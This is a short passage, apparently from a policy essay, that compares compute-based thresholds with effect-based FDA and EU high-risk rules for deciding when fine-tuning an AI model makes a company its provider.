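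A compute threshold can also be too strict. A company that used half of the original computation to teach a model another language would become a provider even if the model's refusals stayed intact. The threshold's advantage is that a company can check it before training, without testing the model. The FDA's ordinary rules and the EU's high-risk rules depend on a change's effects, so they work only if someone has measured those effects. A maker that tests its fine-tuned model only on the new task could honestly conclude that it has made a minor change.
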